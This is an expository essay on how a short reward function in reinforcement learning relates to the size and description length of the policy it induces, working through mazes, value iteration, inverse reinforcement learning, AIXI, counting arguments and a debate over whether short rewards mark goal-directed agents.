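# How a short reward function determines a large policy in reinforcement learning

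## Reward functions, policies and three measures of size

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system to make a series of decisions. A designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to whatever happens. A training procedure then searches for a rule for acting, called a policy, that collects a high total. The reward function is often a few lines of code, while the policy may be a neural network with billions of parameters, the numbers that training sets. The short reward function seems to determine the large policy, but it isn't obvious how, or even in what sense the policy is large.

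In July 2020 Michele Campolo published a short essay on an AI safety forum, *Goals and short descriptions*, which linked having a goal to compression. If one simple reward function is enough to generate an agent's behaviour in both a small maze and a huge one, then the goal is a short description of all that behaviour. In the comments, Steven Byrnes was puzzled by this, because winning at chess seemed to him far simpler than the calculations inside a chess-playing network. He made up an example based on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In his example, the code that detects checkmate takes 100 bytes, the code that trains the player takes 50,000 bytes, and the trained network has a billion parameters and takes a billion bytes. It is unclear which of these three sizes should count as the player's complexity.

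The figures are illustrative. Byrnes guessed that Campolo would answer 50,000, realized that they had been measuring different things, and withdrew the objection.

### States, rewards and policies in a small maze

Suppose an agent is in a maze of nine squares, arranged three by three, with no inner walls and an exit in the top right corner. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, and if it moves into the outer wall, it stays where it is. The squares are the states and the moves are the actions. The environment is everything outside the agent that determines which states exist and how actions lead from one state to another.

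The usual mathematical form for this is a Markov decision process, which specifies the states, the actions and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the maze, every probability is 0 or 1. In chess, seen from one side of the board, the states are positions and the opponent's replies are part of the environment.

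Let the reward function give 1 for the move that reaches the exit, which ends the run, and 0 for every other move. A reward like this, zero almost everywhere, is a sparse reward. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinking the later ones:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent next to the exit can get a return of 1. From the bottom left corner the exit is four moves away, so the best possible return is 0.9³, or 0.729. An agent that takes two extra moves gets 0.9⁵, about 0.59. Shorter routes get higher returns because of the discount, since the reward function itself doesn't depend on speed.

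A deterministic policy names one action for each of the eight squares where the agent has a choice, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 such policies. The value function of a policy lists the expected return from each state. Murphy (2025), in the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's aim as choosing the policy that maximizes this value. A policy is optimal if no other policy beats it, and in the maze exactly 16 of the 65,536 are optimal. Under an optimal policy, the agent has to go right in the top row and up in the right-hand column. On the other four squares, either move lies on a shortest path, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. All 16 policies have the same value function, and a procedure that works backwards from the exit finds them almost immediately.

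A program for this reward only has to check whether the agent is on the exit. Adding inner walls or making the maze a thousand squares wide changes the optimal policy but not this check. Campolo used a similar maze to make this point, and contrasted its reward function with one that gives every square its own value with no pattern. Writing down that second function takes about as much text as there are squares, because there is no pattern that would allow a shorter description.

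Textbooks differ over where the reward function belongs. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard introduction, treats the environment as the source of both rewards and states. In Murphy's account, the agent works out its own rewards by comparing its internal state with a goal. Either arrangement can be used to ask how much a reward function determines, as long as the reward function is counted separately from the description of the environment. In chess, for example, the designer writes the checkmate detector, but the rules of the game already exist.

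### Three ways to measure the player

The description length of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it and then stops, however long the program runs. This is usually called Kolmogorov complexity and written K. A million alternating zeros and ones have a tiny K, because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a K of about a million bits. The conditional version, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input.

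K depends on a program's length but not its running time, and Byrnes's guess relied on this. A single program can contain the 50,000 bytes of training code, spend a year on self-play, and then run the network it has produced. The player's description length is therefore at most about 50,000 bytes, provided that the training code includes the rules of chess and the run is repeatable. Computers normally draw their "random" numbers from a deterministic generator, so making the run repeatable only requires recording the generator's starting value, which takes a few bytes.

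It has to be "at most" because nobody can compute K in general. No program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop, so a known program gives only an upper bound on K. The 100-byte figure measures something narrower, a conditional description length, which is how much more text it takes to specify the player given the rules and the rest of the training code.

K also depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A program written in one language can run in another with an interpreter placed in front of it, so switching languages adds at most the length of the interpreter, whatever the object is. The choice of language hardly matters for a billion-byte object, but it matters a great deal for a 100-byte checkmate detector. The interpreter could easily be longer than the detector, and a language with a built-in checkmate command would shrink the detector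 to almost nothing.

Stored size is the number of bytes a policy takes up in storage, which is a billion for the network in the example. A policy table for the nine-square maze needs two bits for each of eight squares, or 16 bits in all. For a maze a thousand squares on a side, the same kind of table takes about 250 kilobytes. Stored size is easy to measure but not very informative, because it depends so much on the format. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, point to a range of methods that compress networks heavily, for example by keeping fewer bits per parameter. The true complexity of a network can therefore be much smaller than its parameter count suggests.

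Running size is the size of the smallest circuit, or the smallest fast program, that picks the right action in each state. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates that takes in the state as bits and outputs the action as bits. Byrnes at first had something like this in mind, the complexity of whatever is operating while the agent plays. Nobody knows the running size of the chess player in the example. Its network is fast, so the running size is at most roughly a billion bytes, though a far smaller network might choose the same moves. (A circuit would be somewhat bigger than the network, because this type of network applies the same parameters at many squares of the board and a circuit needs a separate copy for each.) The running size is at least roughly the description length, because any fast program that picks the right actions is also a description of the policy.

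Counting circuits or fast programs makes only a moderate difference. For fast programs, theorists use KT, which adds the length of a description to the time a machine needs to compute any single bit of the object from it. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) restates a theorem by Allender and colleagues that KT and circuit size are each bounded by a fixed polynomial in the other and the number of input bits. Converting between the two measures could therefore remove a gap between a thousand and a million, but not an exponential gap. For policies, the exponential gap is the one that matters. If a state takes m bits to write down and there are two actions, the full table has 2ᵐ entries, and the question is whether the running size grows like some power of m or more like the table.

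Description length and running size differ most for perfect play. A program can play chess perfectly by following every possible continuation to the end of the game and picking the move with the best guaranteed result. It needs the rules, the checkmate detector and a short search loop. That is probably less text than the training code, so perfect chess may well have a smaller description length than the network's imperfect chess. But the search for even the first move would take impossibly long, so the program gives no useful bound on running size.

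Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, raise the same puzzle about the real AlphaZero. The rules of the game and the learning algorithm are short, yet the network takes up megabytes and embodies knowledge of openings, tactics and the relative values of pieces. On the standard theory, the K of a computed output can exceed the K of the input plus the K of the function that computes it by at most a constant, so training added almost nothing. They argue that this theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For an observer with limited computing power, having the AlphaZero algorithm is very different from having the result of running it for thousands of hours on specialised chips. They propose their own time-limited measure, epiplexity, which is roughly the length of the program that best compresses a body of data within a fixed running time.

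An experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows that equally short rules can produce results that differ greatly in how hard they are to learn to predict. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, and at every step a fixed rule updates each cell based on that cell and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to specify any one of them. Finzi and colleagues ran three of the rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15 the models soon predicted as well as possible. With rule 30 they made no progress, and with rule 54 they kept improving slowly as they got more compute. A modest circuit could compute the final row for rule 30, since 48 steps on 64 cells is 3,072 applications of an eight-bit rule, but the models failed to find that computation. None of the three sizes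 measures how hard a policy is to learn.

### The reward function as the most succinct definition of a task

The view that the reward function is more compact than the policy goes back at least to 2000. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They wanted to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, not to explain how training gets from a short reward to a large policy. Inferring the reward could help a machine learn a skill from an expert, or help a scientist work out what a foraging bee is optimising.

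The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the method, uses the example of driving. Listing and weighting everything a good driver cares about is hopeless, but we can record people driving and look for a reward function that explains what they do. If that function is short and carries over to new situations, it is more useful than a copy of the driver's actions.

This programme assumed that reward functions are succinct, and lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list this as a "presupposition". The assumption is about description length in particular. Stored as a table with one number per state, the reward function for the small maze has nine entries and the policy has eight, so the reward function saves nothing. It is shorter only when nearly all the entries are zero and a short rule picks out the exception. Ng and Russell favoured such reward functions by penalising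 the total size of the entries, which favours tables with few nonzero ones. For some tasks there is no saving, because a reward function could hardly be shorter than a policy such as "always go right".

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is also hard because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits anything because it makes every policy optimal, and doubling every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell preferred, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed action better than the next best by the widest possible margin.

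*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that choosing the shortest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify their reward function. Because people don't act optimally, one has to infer both a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. Some of the shortest pairs that reproduce a person's policy are degenerate, such as a pair whose planner ignores the reward and outputs the behaviour directly. For any sensible pair, there is also another of about the same length that flips the sign of the reward and produces the same policy, by treating the person as someone who wants the opposite and reliably fails to get it.

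The claim that reward functions are transferable also needs qualification. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a reward function inferred in one environment is not guaranteed to be accurate in another, even when actions have nearly the same effects in both. The same is true after a small change in the discount factor. This is because behaviour in the old environment can't distinguish between reward functions that disagree only about what to do in the new one. The problem applies to inferred rewards. A hand-written checkmate detector would work on a larger board with little or no change, although the policy would have to be recomputed.

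## How an ideal procedure computes a policy from a reward function

On six of the eight squares in the small maze, every move earns a reward of 0, so the rewards alone can't tell an agent which way to go. An ideal procedure, meaning one with unlimited time and memory that always returns an optimal policy, fills this gap by working out how much each state is worth. The condition that these values must satisfy is the Bellman optimality equation, which the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s:

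V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

Here V*(s) is the best expected return from state s, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a there, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states if the transition is random.

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) explains that the equation has exactly one solution, even though it defines V* in terms of itself. If you put any guess at the values into the right-hand side, the result is at most γ times as far from V* as the guess was. Repeating this step therefore converges to V* from any starting guess, and at least one deterministic policy achieves those values in every state at once.

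*RL value iteration*, an excerpt from Sutton and Barto's textbook, turns the equation into an update rule. The program starts by guessing a value for every state, usually 0. It then computes the equation's right-hand side for each state and stores the results as the new values. One pass through the states is called a sweep, and the whole method is called value iteration.

### Value iteration in a corridor

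Take a corridor of four squares with an exit to the right of square 4. The agent can move left or right, and moving left from square 1 leaves it where it is. Entering the exit earns 1 and ends the run, every other move earns 0, and γ is 0.9.

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sweep 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Sweep 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
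| Sweep 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The first sweep changes only the value of square 4, because no other square has a move that gives a reward. In the second sweep, moving right from square 3 gives no reward but leads to a square worth 1, so square 3 is worth 0.9 × 1. The value then spreads one square further with each sweep. A fifth sweep changes nothing, so the equation holds at every square and these are the optimal values.

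To get the policy, the program compares the moves on each square. On square 2, moving right is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and moving left is worth 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.66, so the agent should move right. Moving right is also worth more on the other three squares. The reward function contains no directions, so the program derives them by combining it with the layout of the corridor.

When actions have random results, value iteration may approach the exact values without ever reaching them. Policy iteration, a related method, avoids this. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that computes the values of its current policy, switches in every state to the action that looks best by those values, and repeats. A finite problem has only finitely many deterministic policies, so with exact arithmetic the improvements must stop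 at an optimal one.

### Larger mazes and Campolo's formula

A table of moves for a maze of 10 × 10 squares takes 200 bits, at two bits per square. For a maze of 1,000 × 1,000 squares, it takes 2 million bits. The reward program and the value iteration program are the same length for both mazes, although value iteration has to run for longer on the large one. If the large maze has no inner walls and the exit is in a corner, the opposite corner is 1,998 moves away, so value iteration needs 1,998 sweeps to reach it. That takes about 8 billion evaluations of single moves, which an ordinary computer can do easily.

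The procedure has to run to the end. Programmers usually stop value iteration once a sweep changes no value by more than a small threshold. With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.01, it would stop after 45 sweeps in the large maze. By then 1,080 squares near the exit would have nonzero values. The rest of the million would still be at 0, with their four moves tied. The policy would be useless almost everywhere, even though every value would be accurate to within 0.01.

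Campolo summed up the relation between the short program and the long table in a formula:

π = RL(p(D))

D is data about the environment, such as a map of the maze. The procedure p reads the map, finds the exit, and returns a reward function. RL is an ideal training procedure that takes this reward function and returns the policy π. D and π grow with the maze, but p and RL stay the same length. Campolo compared p to a compressor that extracts the goal-relevant part of the data, and RL to a decompressor that expands it into a full policy.

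The comparison is helpful, but the formula omits the environment. An ordinary decompressor can restore a file from its compressed version alone. RL can't compute a policy from a reward function alone, because "1 for reaching the top right corner, 0 otherwise" doesn't specify where the walls are. Two mazes with the same exit and different walls have the same reward function but need different policies. The formula π = RL(p(D), D), which includes the environment as a second input, would be more accurate. Campolo probably had this in mind, since his reply to Byrnes describes RL as a procedure that interacts with the environment.

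The second input can be large. A maze of 1,000 × 1,000 squares has 1,998,000 places where an inner wall could stand, so a map of randomly placed walls takes about 2 million bits, about as many as the table of moves. For such a maze, the reward function supplies only a tiny part of the information that determines the policy. Bounds on a policy's description length therefore have to count the environment separately.

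### Getting the environment from a model or from experience

Suppose someone swaps the controls in the corridor, so that "left" moves the agent right and "right" moves it left. The reward function is unchanged, but the optimal policy is now "left" on every square. No procedure could discover this from the reward function alone, however long it ran. A procedure also needs either a description of how actions change states or a chance to try the actions and observe the results.

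With enough trials, a program can estimate an environment's transition probabilities and then compute a policy as if it had been given them. In the model-based approach that Chi and colleagues describe, the program tries every action in every state many times and records how often each next state follows. It uses these frequencies as estimates of the probabilities in the Bellman equation, then runs value iteration. If the designer later writes a different reward function, the program can reuse its estimates without collecting new data.

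*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes this separation further. The agent explores without a reward function and records what happens. Someone then supplies a reward function, and the paper's algorithm computes a near-optimal policy from that record, even if the reward function was chosen to make the task as hard as possible. In this kind of problem, learning the rewards rarely takes much additional experience, because an agent has to visit every significant combination of state and action many times to learn where actions lead, and those visits are enough to learn the rewards too.

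Some of the planning can even happen before the reward function is known. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that try this, several of which build on the successor representation. For a given policy and starting state, the successor representation lists how much time the agent will spend in each state, with later time discounted. An agent that starts in square 1 of the corridor and always moves right spends one step in each square, so the list is 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The rewards it collects on leaving those squares are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 0.729, the value that took four sweeps to compute.

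The corridor has only 16 deterministic policies. A program could store a list for each policy and each starting square, and find the best policy for any reward function by multiplying and comparing. This would be an ideal procedure with everything about the environment computed in advance. A large maze has far too many policies for that, so practical methods train networks to approximate the lists, or to approximate optimal values for a range of reward functions. These methods return policies that are only approximately optimal.

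### Ties between equally good moves

In Campolo's formula, RL is a function, so it must return a single policy, but often many policies are optimal. The three-by-three maze has 16 optimal policies. A maze with 1,000 squares on a side has 2 to the power of 998,001, because moving up and moving right are equally good on 998,001 of its squares.

The policy can depend heavily on how RL breaks ties. If it always breaks them by going up, it returns a policy that fits in one sentence: go up if there is room, otherwise go right. If it flips a coin for each tie, it returns a table with 998,001 random bits, which no short program could reproduce without the coin flips. Both policies earn the same return, so the extra bits have nothing to do with the reward or the maze.

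A gambling problem in *RL value iteration* has less obvious ties between optimal actions. A gambler wants to reach $100 by betting whole dollars that a coin will land heads, which it does 40% of the time. The reward is 1 for reaching $100 and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so the value of holding a given amount is the chance of reaching $100 from it. The textbook plots a jagged policy that bets everything at $50 but not at $51. It notes that this is one of a family of optimal policies and leaves the reader to work out the others.

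One optimal policy for a gambler trying to reach $100 is to bet everything when holding $50 or less, and just enough to reach $100 when holding more. At $51 this means betting $49, but betting $1 gives exactly the same chance of winning. A program that breaks ties in favour of the largest bet produces a smooth, simple policy, while another rule produces a jagged one.

Ties can also stop a procedure from finishing. A simple version of policy iteration may switch back and forth forever between equally good policies, a bug that readers are asked to fix in one of the textbook's exercises. Keeping the current action unless another is strictly better prevents this.

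### Backward induction in two-player games

For games such as chess, the corresponding method is backward induction, or minimax. The program assigns values to finished games, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and then works back through the earlier positions. A position gets the highest value among its successors if the player is to move and the lowest if the opponent is to move, on the assumption that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player.

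In one game small enough to solve by hand, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. With one or two stones left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With three left, the player loses, because either choice leaves the opponent with one or two. With four or five, the player can win by leaving three. With six, the player loses again, and the pattern repeats, so the winning policy is to leave a multiple of three. The reward program only has to check who took the last stone, whatever the size of the pile.

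Unlike minimax, the Bellman equation treats the opponent as part of the environment, assigning a probability to each reply and averaging over the replies. Suppose the opponent always takes one stone. With three stones left, the agent can win by taking one, because the opponent then takes one and leaves the last. Taking two would lose. Solving the Bellman equation for this opponent gives the winning move, but minimax rates both moves as losses. The two calculations use the same rules and reward and differ only in what they assume about the opponent.

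As Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, point out, the exhaustive search that would play chess perfectly would also solve go and backgammon, given infinite computing power. (Backgammon has dice, so the search also has to average over rolls.)

### Problems that no program can solve

So far the agent has known which state it is in. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, it gets only clues, such as a noisy sensor reading, and has to choose its actions based on everything it has seen and done. In the extreme case, the agent sees nothing. In the three-by-three maze without inner walls, a blind agent can get out from any square by moving up twice, then right twice. With random movements and inner walls, finding the best blind sequence becomes much harder.

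In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) describe how the difficulty of computing a policy for a fixed number of steps depends on what the agent can observe. With full observation, the computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For a blind agent the problem is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. For POMDPs in general it is PSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard and probably harder. An ideal procedure has unlimited time, so it can compute the policy in all three cases.

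Without a fixed number of steps, an ideal procedure may not exist. In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved that it is undecidable whether any policy for a given POMDP has an expected return above a given threshold. This means that no program can answer the question correctly in every case, however long it runs. The proof adapts an earlier result about simple machines that change state at random as they read a string of letters. No program can always tell whether some string makes such a machine accept with a probability above a threshold. Choosing a string for the machine is like choosing a sequence of actions for a blind agent.

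The result also holds with discounting, though it matters less. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 to the return. Given enough time, a program can therefore get within 0.01 of the best possible return by planning only those 66 steps. But it can't always decide whether the exact optimum is above or below a threshold. Without discounting, later steps may matter as much as early ones, and even approximate planning is undecidable.

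An agent that doesn't know its environment at all has a still harder problem. In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a theoretical agent for any environment that a computer program could simulate. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action at step k on one line:

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The final sum runs over every program q that fits the agent's history so far and a possible future. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment, and its weight halves with each extra bit of length ℓ(q), so simpler environments get more weight. The bracket adds up the rewards until the agent's life ends at step m. The alternating max and Σ signs describe a tree search like the one for backgammon, which chooses the best action and averages over what the environment might do next. The rewards can be as sparse as 1 for winning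 a game of chess, −1 for losing it, and 0 at all other times.

No program can compute AIXI's actions in general, because that would require knowing what every possible program will eventually output. Some uncomputable quantities are still limit computable, which means that a program can keep revising its answer and will eventually settle on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI with an infinite future isn't even limit computable under its usual definition. Part of the reason is that a program refining its estimates of two actions' values can discover that they differ but can never confirm that they are equal. Leike and Hutter avoid this problem by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best, and with a modified value function this version is limit computable.

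AIXI therefore shows that a short definition differs from a short description length, which depends only on programs that output the object. If AIXI's lifetime is fixed, its policy is a finite table that some program outputs, but there is no general method for finding that program.

The choice of programming language also matters more here than for description length, which it changed only by a constant. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses earlier proofs that badly chosen initial weights can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. The agent may never try the actions that would correct its mistaken expectations, so adding deliberate exploration helps.

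Researchers have built rough approximations of the ideal procedure. According to Hutter, one learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker, and Pacman without being given the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes such algorithms as impractical, because brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in ability.

### How real training differs

An ideal procedure exists in principle for most practical problems, but they have far too many states for it to be run. Vernade and colleagues use a simulated running robot with six joints as their example. Dividing six joint angles and six joint speeds into ten levels each gives 10¹² states, before counting the position of the body. Each further quantity multiplies the number by ten. Real training therefore adjusts the parameters of a network instead of storing a value or an action for every state, so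 it can only return policies that the network can represent. It also learns from a sample of experience, which may not include the states that matter.

Many training methods approximate policy iteration. In the actor-critic methods that Vernade and colleagues describe, one network, the critic, estimates how good each action is under the current policy. Training shifts a second network, the actor, towards actions with high estimates. Both steps are approximate, so the argument that policy iteration must end at an optimal policy no longer applies.

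In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) measured how often real training reaches the optimum. They listed every state and transition in 155 environments from standard benchmarks, including shortened Atari games, so that they could compute the optimal returns exactly. Some of the environments had tens of millions of states. They then trained agents with two common algorithms for five million steps each. PPO, which directly adjusts the probabilities of actions, found an optimal policy in 95 of the environments, and DQN, which learns the values of actions, found one in 117. In 36 environments, neither algorithm found one.

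These environments were fairly favourable to training because none involved chance. A fixed list of actions is enough to play them perfectly, so the networks didn't need to generalise to unfamiliar states. In theory, they could still have been much harder, because if only one sequence of actions earns a reward, an algorithm may have to try about half of all possible sequences to have an even chance of finding it. In this worst case, the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions available, would take about 10²⁵ steps of training to solve, whereas PPO and DQN both solved them in under 1.5 million.

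Laidlaw and colleagues trace much of this success to a property of the environments. In about two-thirds of them, an agent can act optimally by choosing the action that would be best if all its later moves were random. The corridor has this property too. An agent that moves at random gets expected returns of about 0.27, 0.34, 0.47 and 0.71 from the four squares, so always stepping towards the square with the higher return leads straight to the exit. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 environments with this property, but in only 15 of the 51 without it.

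## Proofs about description length: what a short reward can specify

For the maze a thousand squares wide, value iteration turned a one-line reward into a table that takes 2 million bits to store. But the table's description length isn't much greater than the reward's, and for finite environments the proof takes only a few lines.

Let M be an environment with finitely many states and actions, and let R be a reward function for it. Suppose that the probabilities, the rewards and the discount factor are all exact fractions. Choose a planner, meaning a program that takes in M and R and returns an optimal policy, and give it a fixed rule for breaking ties. Policy iteration with exact arithmetic will do. If π* is the policy it returns, then

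K(π* | M) ≤ K(R | M) + c

This holds because we can attach the planner to the shortest program that computes R from M. The combined program computes R, runs the planner on M and R, and prints π*, so the shortest program for π* can't be longer. The constant c covers the planner, the tie rule and the code that joins the parts, and it is the same for every environment and reward.

In an ordinary programming language, a planner might take thirty lines, so c would be several thousand bits. The bound is then useless for the three-by-three maze, whose policy table takes only 16 bits. For the large maze without inner walls, the policy table takes 2 million bits, so a bound of several thousand is a large reduction.

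The bound covers only the optimal policy that the tie rule selects. If a problem has N optimal policies, a program can specify any of the others by listing all N in a fixed order and picking one by its number. This adds about log₂ N bits to the program's length, or 998,001 bits for the large maze.

### A reward function for any policy

Now start from a policy and look for a reward. Take any deterministic policy π, however arbitrary, and let the reward function R_π pay 1 for doing what π does in the current state and 0 for anything else. If runs never end and γ is 0.9, an agent that follows π gets 1 at every step, for a return of 10. An agent that departs from π gets 0 for that step and at most 0.9 × 10 = 9 from then on. So π is the only optimal policy. A program for R_π needs a program for π and a line that compares two actions, which gives

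K(R_π | M) ≤ K(π | M) + c′

This reward can fail when runs end. In the corridor of four squares, let π be "always move right". An agent on square 4 that follows π gets 1 for leaving, which ends the run. If it instead steps back and forth between squares 3 and 4 forever, it gets 1 on every second move, for a return of about 4.7. Subtracting 1 from every reward solves the problem. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses such a reward, which pays 0 for an approved action and −1 for any other. Following π then gives a return of 0, and any departure from π gives a negative return, whether or not runs end.

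Together, the two inequalities show that, given the environment, the shortest reward function that makes the planner return π is as long as the shortest description of π, up to a constant. It is at most c′ longer, because R_π is one such reward, and at most c shorter, because any such reward plus the planner is a description of π. The policy for leaving the maze has a short reward because the policy itself is compressible, and no short reward induces a policy with no pattern.

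A particular reward function can still be much longer than its optimal policy. For example, an agent in a corridor of 1,000 squares might get a reward of 1 for reaching the exit at the right end and a penalty for every move left. The penalty on each square is a random number between 1 and 2, written to 100 bits. This reward function takes about 100,000 bits to describe, but the optimal policy is "always move right" whatever the random penalties are. Many other changes to a reward function also leave the optimal policy unchanged.

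### Counting the policies within reach

Short rewards can specify only a tiny share of all policies. An environment with 1,000 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2²⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies. There are 2²⁰¹ − 1 strings of at most 200 bits, so there are at most that many programs of that length, and each program computes at most one reward function from M. The planner turns each reward function into one policy. Rewards of at most 200 bits can therefore specify fewer than 2²⁰¹ policies, which is less than one in every 2¹⁷⁹⁹ of the deterministic policies.

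Since this argument only counts programs, it holds for every planner and every environment of that size. To specify even half of the policies, a designer would have to allow rewards of 1,999 bits, about the length of the policy table. The argument also needs the tie rule, because without it a reward of 0 everywhere would make all 2²⁰⁰⁰ policies optimal and specify none of them.

The limit matters only if no short reward function specifies the policy someone wants. A short one is enough for leaving a maze or winning at chess. But the AI theorist Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity of value* that the utility function (roughly, the reward function) of an AI that reliably did the right thing would have to contain a large amount of data, and that an AI that pursued something simple would not act acceptably. The counting argument doesn't establish this, because it shows only that short reward functions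 can't specify most policies, and most policies are meaningless behavior that nobody wants.

Yudkowsky's thesis is about an AI that must be complete when its makers finish it and can't learn more by observing people. That restriction matters here because the inequalities above measure description length given M. If M includes people, it contains much information about what they value. A short reward that refers to them could then specify a policy that would take far more text to specify without them, though it doesn't follow that anyone knows how to write such a reward.

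### Can a simple problem have a complex solution?

If a designer has to describe the environment as well, its length goes into the bound. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, proved a result of this form while looking for a way to measure how difficult a task is. Take a deterministic environment that a program can simulate, and consider all the policies that collect the most reward in t steps. The simplest of them has a description length of at most

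K(environment, including its reward rule) + K(t) + constant

The proof again describes a program, which simulates the environment, tries every possible sequence of actions up to step t, and keeps the one that scores highest. The term K(t) appears because the program must include t, the step at which it stops. This term is small, since a number up to a million takes only about 20 bits.

There is no matching lower bound, because a complex environment can have a very simple best policy. Hernández-Orallo imagines an environment that shows the agent an incompressible series of zeros and ones and rewards it for copying each one. The list of correct actions is as complex as the series, but the policy "copy what you see" takes one line. Judging a task by the complexity of its best policy can also make it look harder than it is. In one of his illustrative plots, the best policy has complexity 30,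 but one with complexity 14 scores almost as well.

Hernández-Orallo adds that the upper bound can fail for measures that include computing time, and gives chess as an example. Results on circuit size show how large this gap can be.

An earlier online dispute about human values concerned the same bound. One participant argued that simple goals can lead to enormous complexity. For example, the goal of winning at go leads to elaborate go-playing programs, and an agent with the goal of filling the universe with something simple would need nuclear fusion and travel between galaxies. Another replied that this confused complexity with difficulty. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, a program can check each one and pick the best, so a description of the best outcome need only be a constant longer than a description of the set of outcomes and the goal.

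The first participant then offered the problem of finding a number whose sine is 0. This simple problem has infinitely many solutions, including multiples of π so large and patternless that writing them down would take millions of digits. The second participant narrowed the claim, saying that no simple problem has *only* complex solutions. This is the same issue as the ties in the maze, where most optimal policies are long but at least one is short.

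Someone else brought up the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map. It takes a sentence to state, and its known proofs are very long. But a short program that checks all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find one, so at least one proof has a short description. The narrowed claim is correct for any problem that has a solution and for which a program can check proposed solutions. It doesn't help someone who has to find the solution in a reasonable time, which was the first participant's concern.

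The two also disagreed about a civilisation that spreads across a galaxy. The phrase "a galaxy-conquering civilisation" is short, but a description of a real one would need many bits about how it developed. Much of that information would come from the galaxy, so in the inequality for K(π* | M) it belongs to M and doesn't count towards the length of the policy.

### Short rewards as a mark of goal-directedness

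Campolo wanted to distinguish agents that have goals from agents that merely behave. Every policy π maximizes some reward function R_π, so maximizing a reward function isn't enough to show that an agent has a goal. Campolo proposed comparing the length of the reward function with the size of the environment. A typical lookup table has a description about as long as its list of observations, so no short reward induces it. The maze-leaving agent counts as having a goal under this test, because its reward function doesn't get longer as the maze grows.

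Campolo built on a comparison by Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, of two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One program uses minimax and the other looks up each move in a table. If the winning condition changes, only the minimax program still wins. In the original game the two programs make the same moves, so their policies are identical and have the same description length. The difference appears only when the environment changes, so Campolo applied his test to the procedure that produces a policy for each environment.

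Shah replied with the counterexample of a policy that always takes action A. Its description is extremely short in every environment, but he would not call it goal-directed. The two inequalities explain why this policy passes the test. A reward of 1 for taking action A and 0 otherwise is about as short as the policy, so testing whether a policy has a short reward is nearly the same as testing whether the policy itself is short.

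Campolo agreed that such an agent has no goal in the ordinary sense, and suggested this might be because it does nothing to make sure it can still take action A if something gets in its way. Its "goal" also concerns only its own output, whereas ordinary goals are usually about the world. Restricting the test to rewards that depend on the state of the world would still let "always move right" pass in the corridor, because that policy is optimal for a reward at the exit. An observer would have to move the exit to the other end to find out whether the agent was heading for it.

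A short description is therefore not enough for having a goal. A goal may not require a short description either, at least in absolute terms. If Yudkowsky is right about human values, a person who pursued all of them consistently would have a long reward function and would surely count as goal-directed. Campolo's comparison with the size of the environment allows for this, since a long reward function can still be much shorter than a table covering every situation a person might meet.

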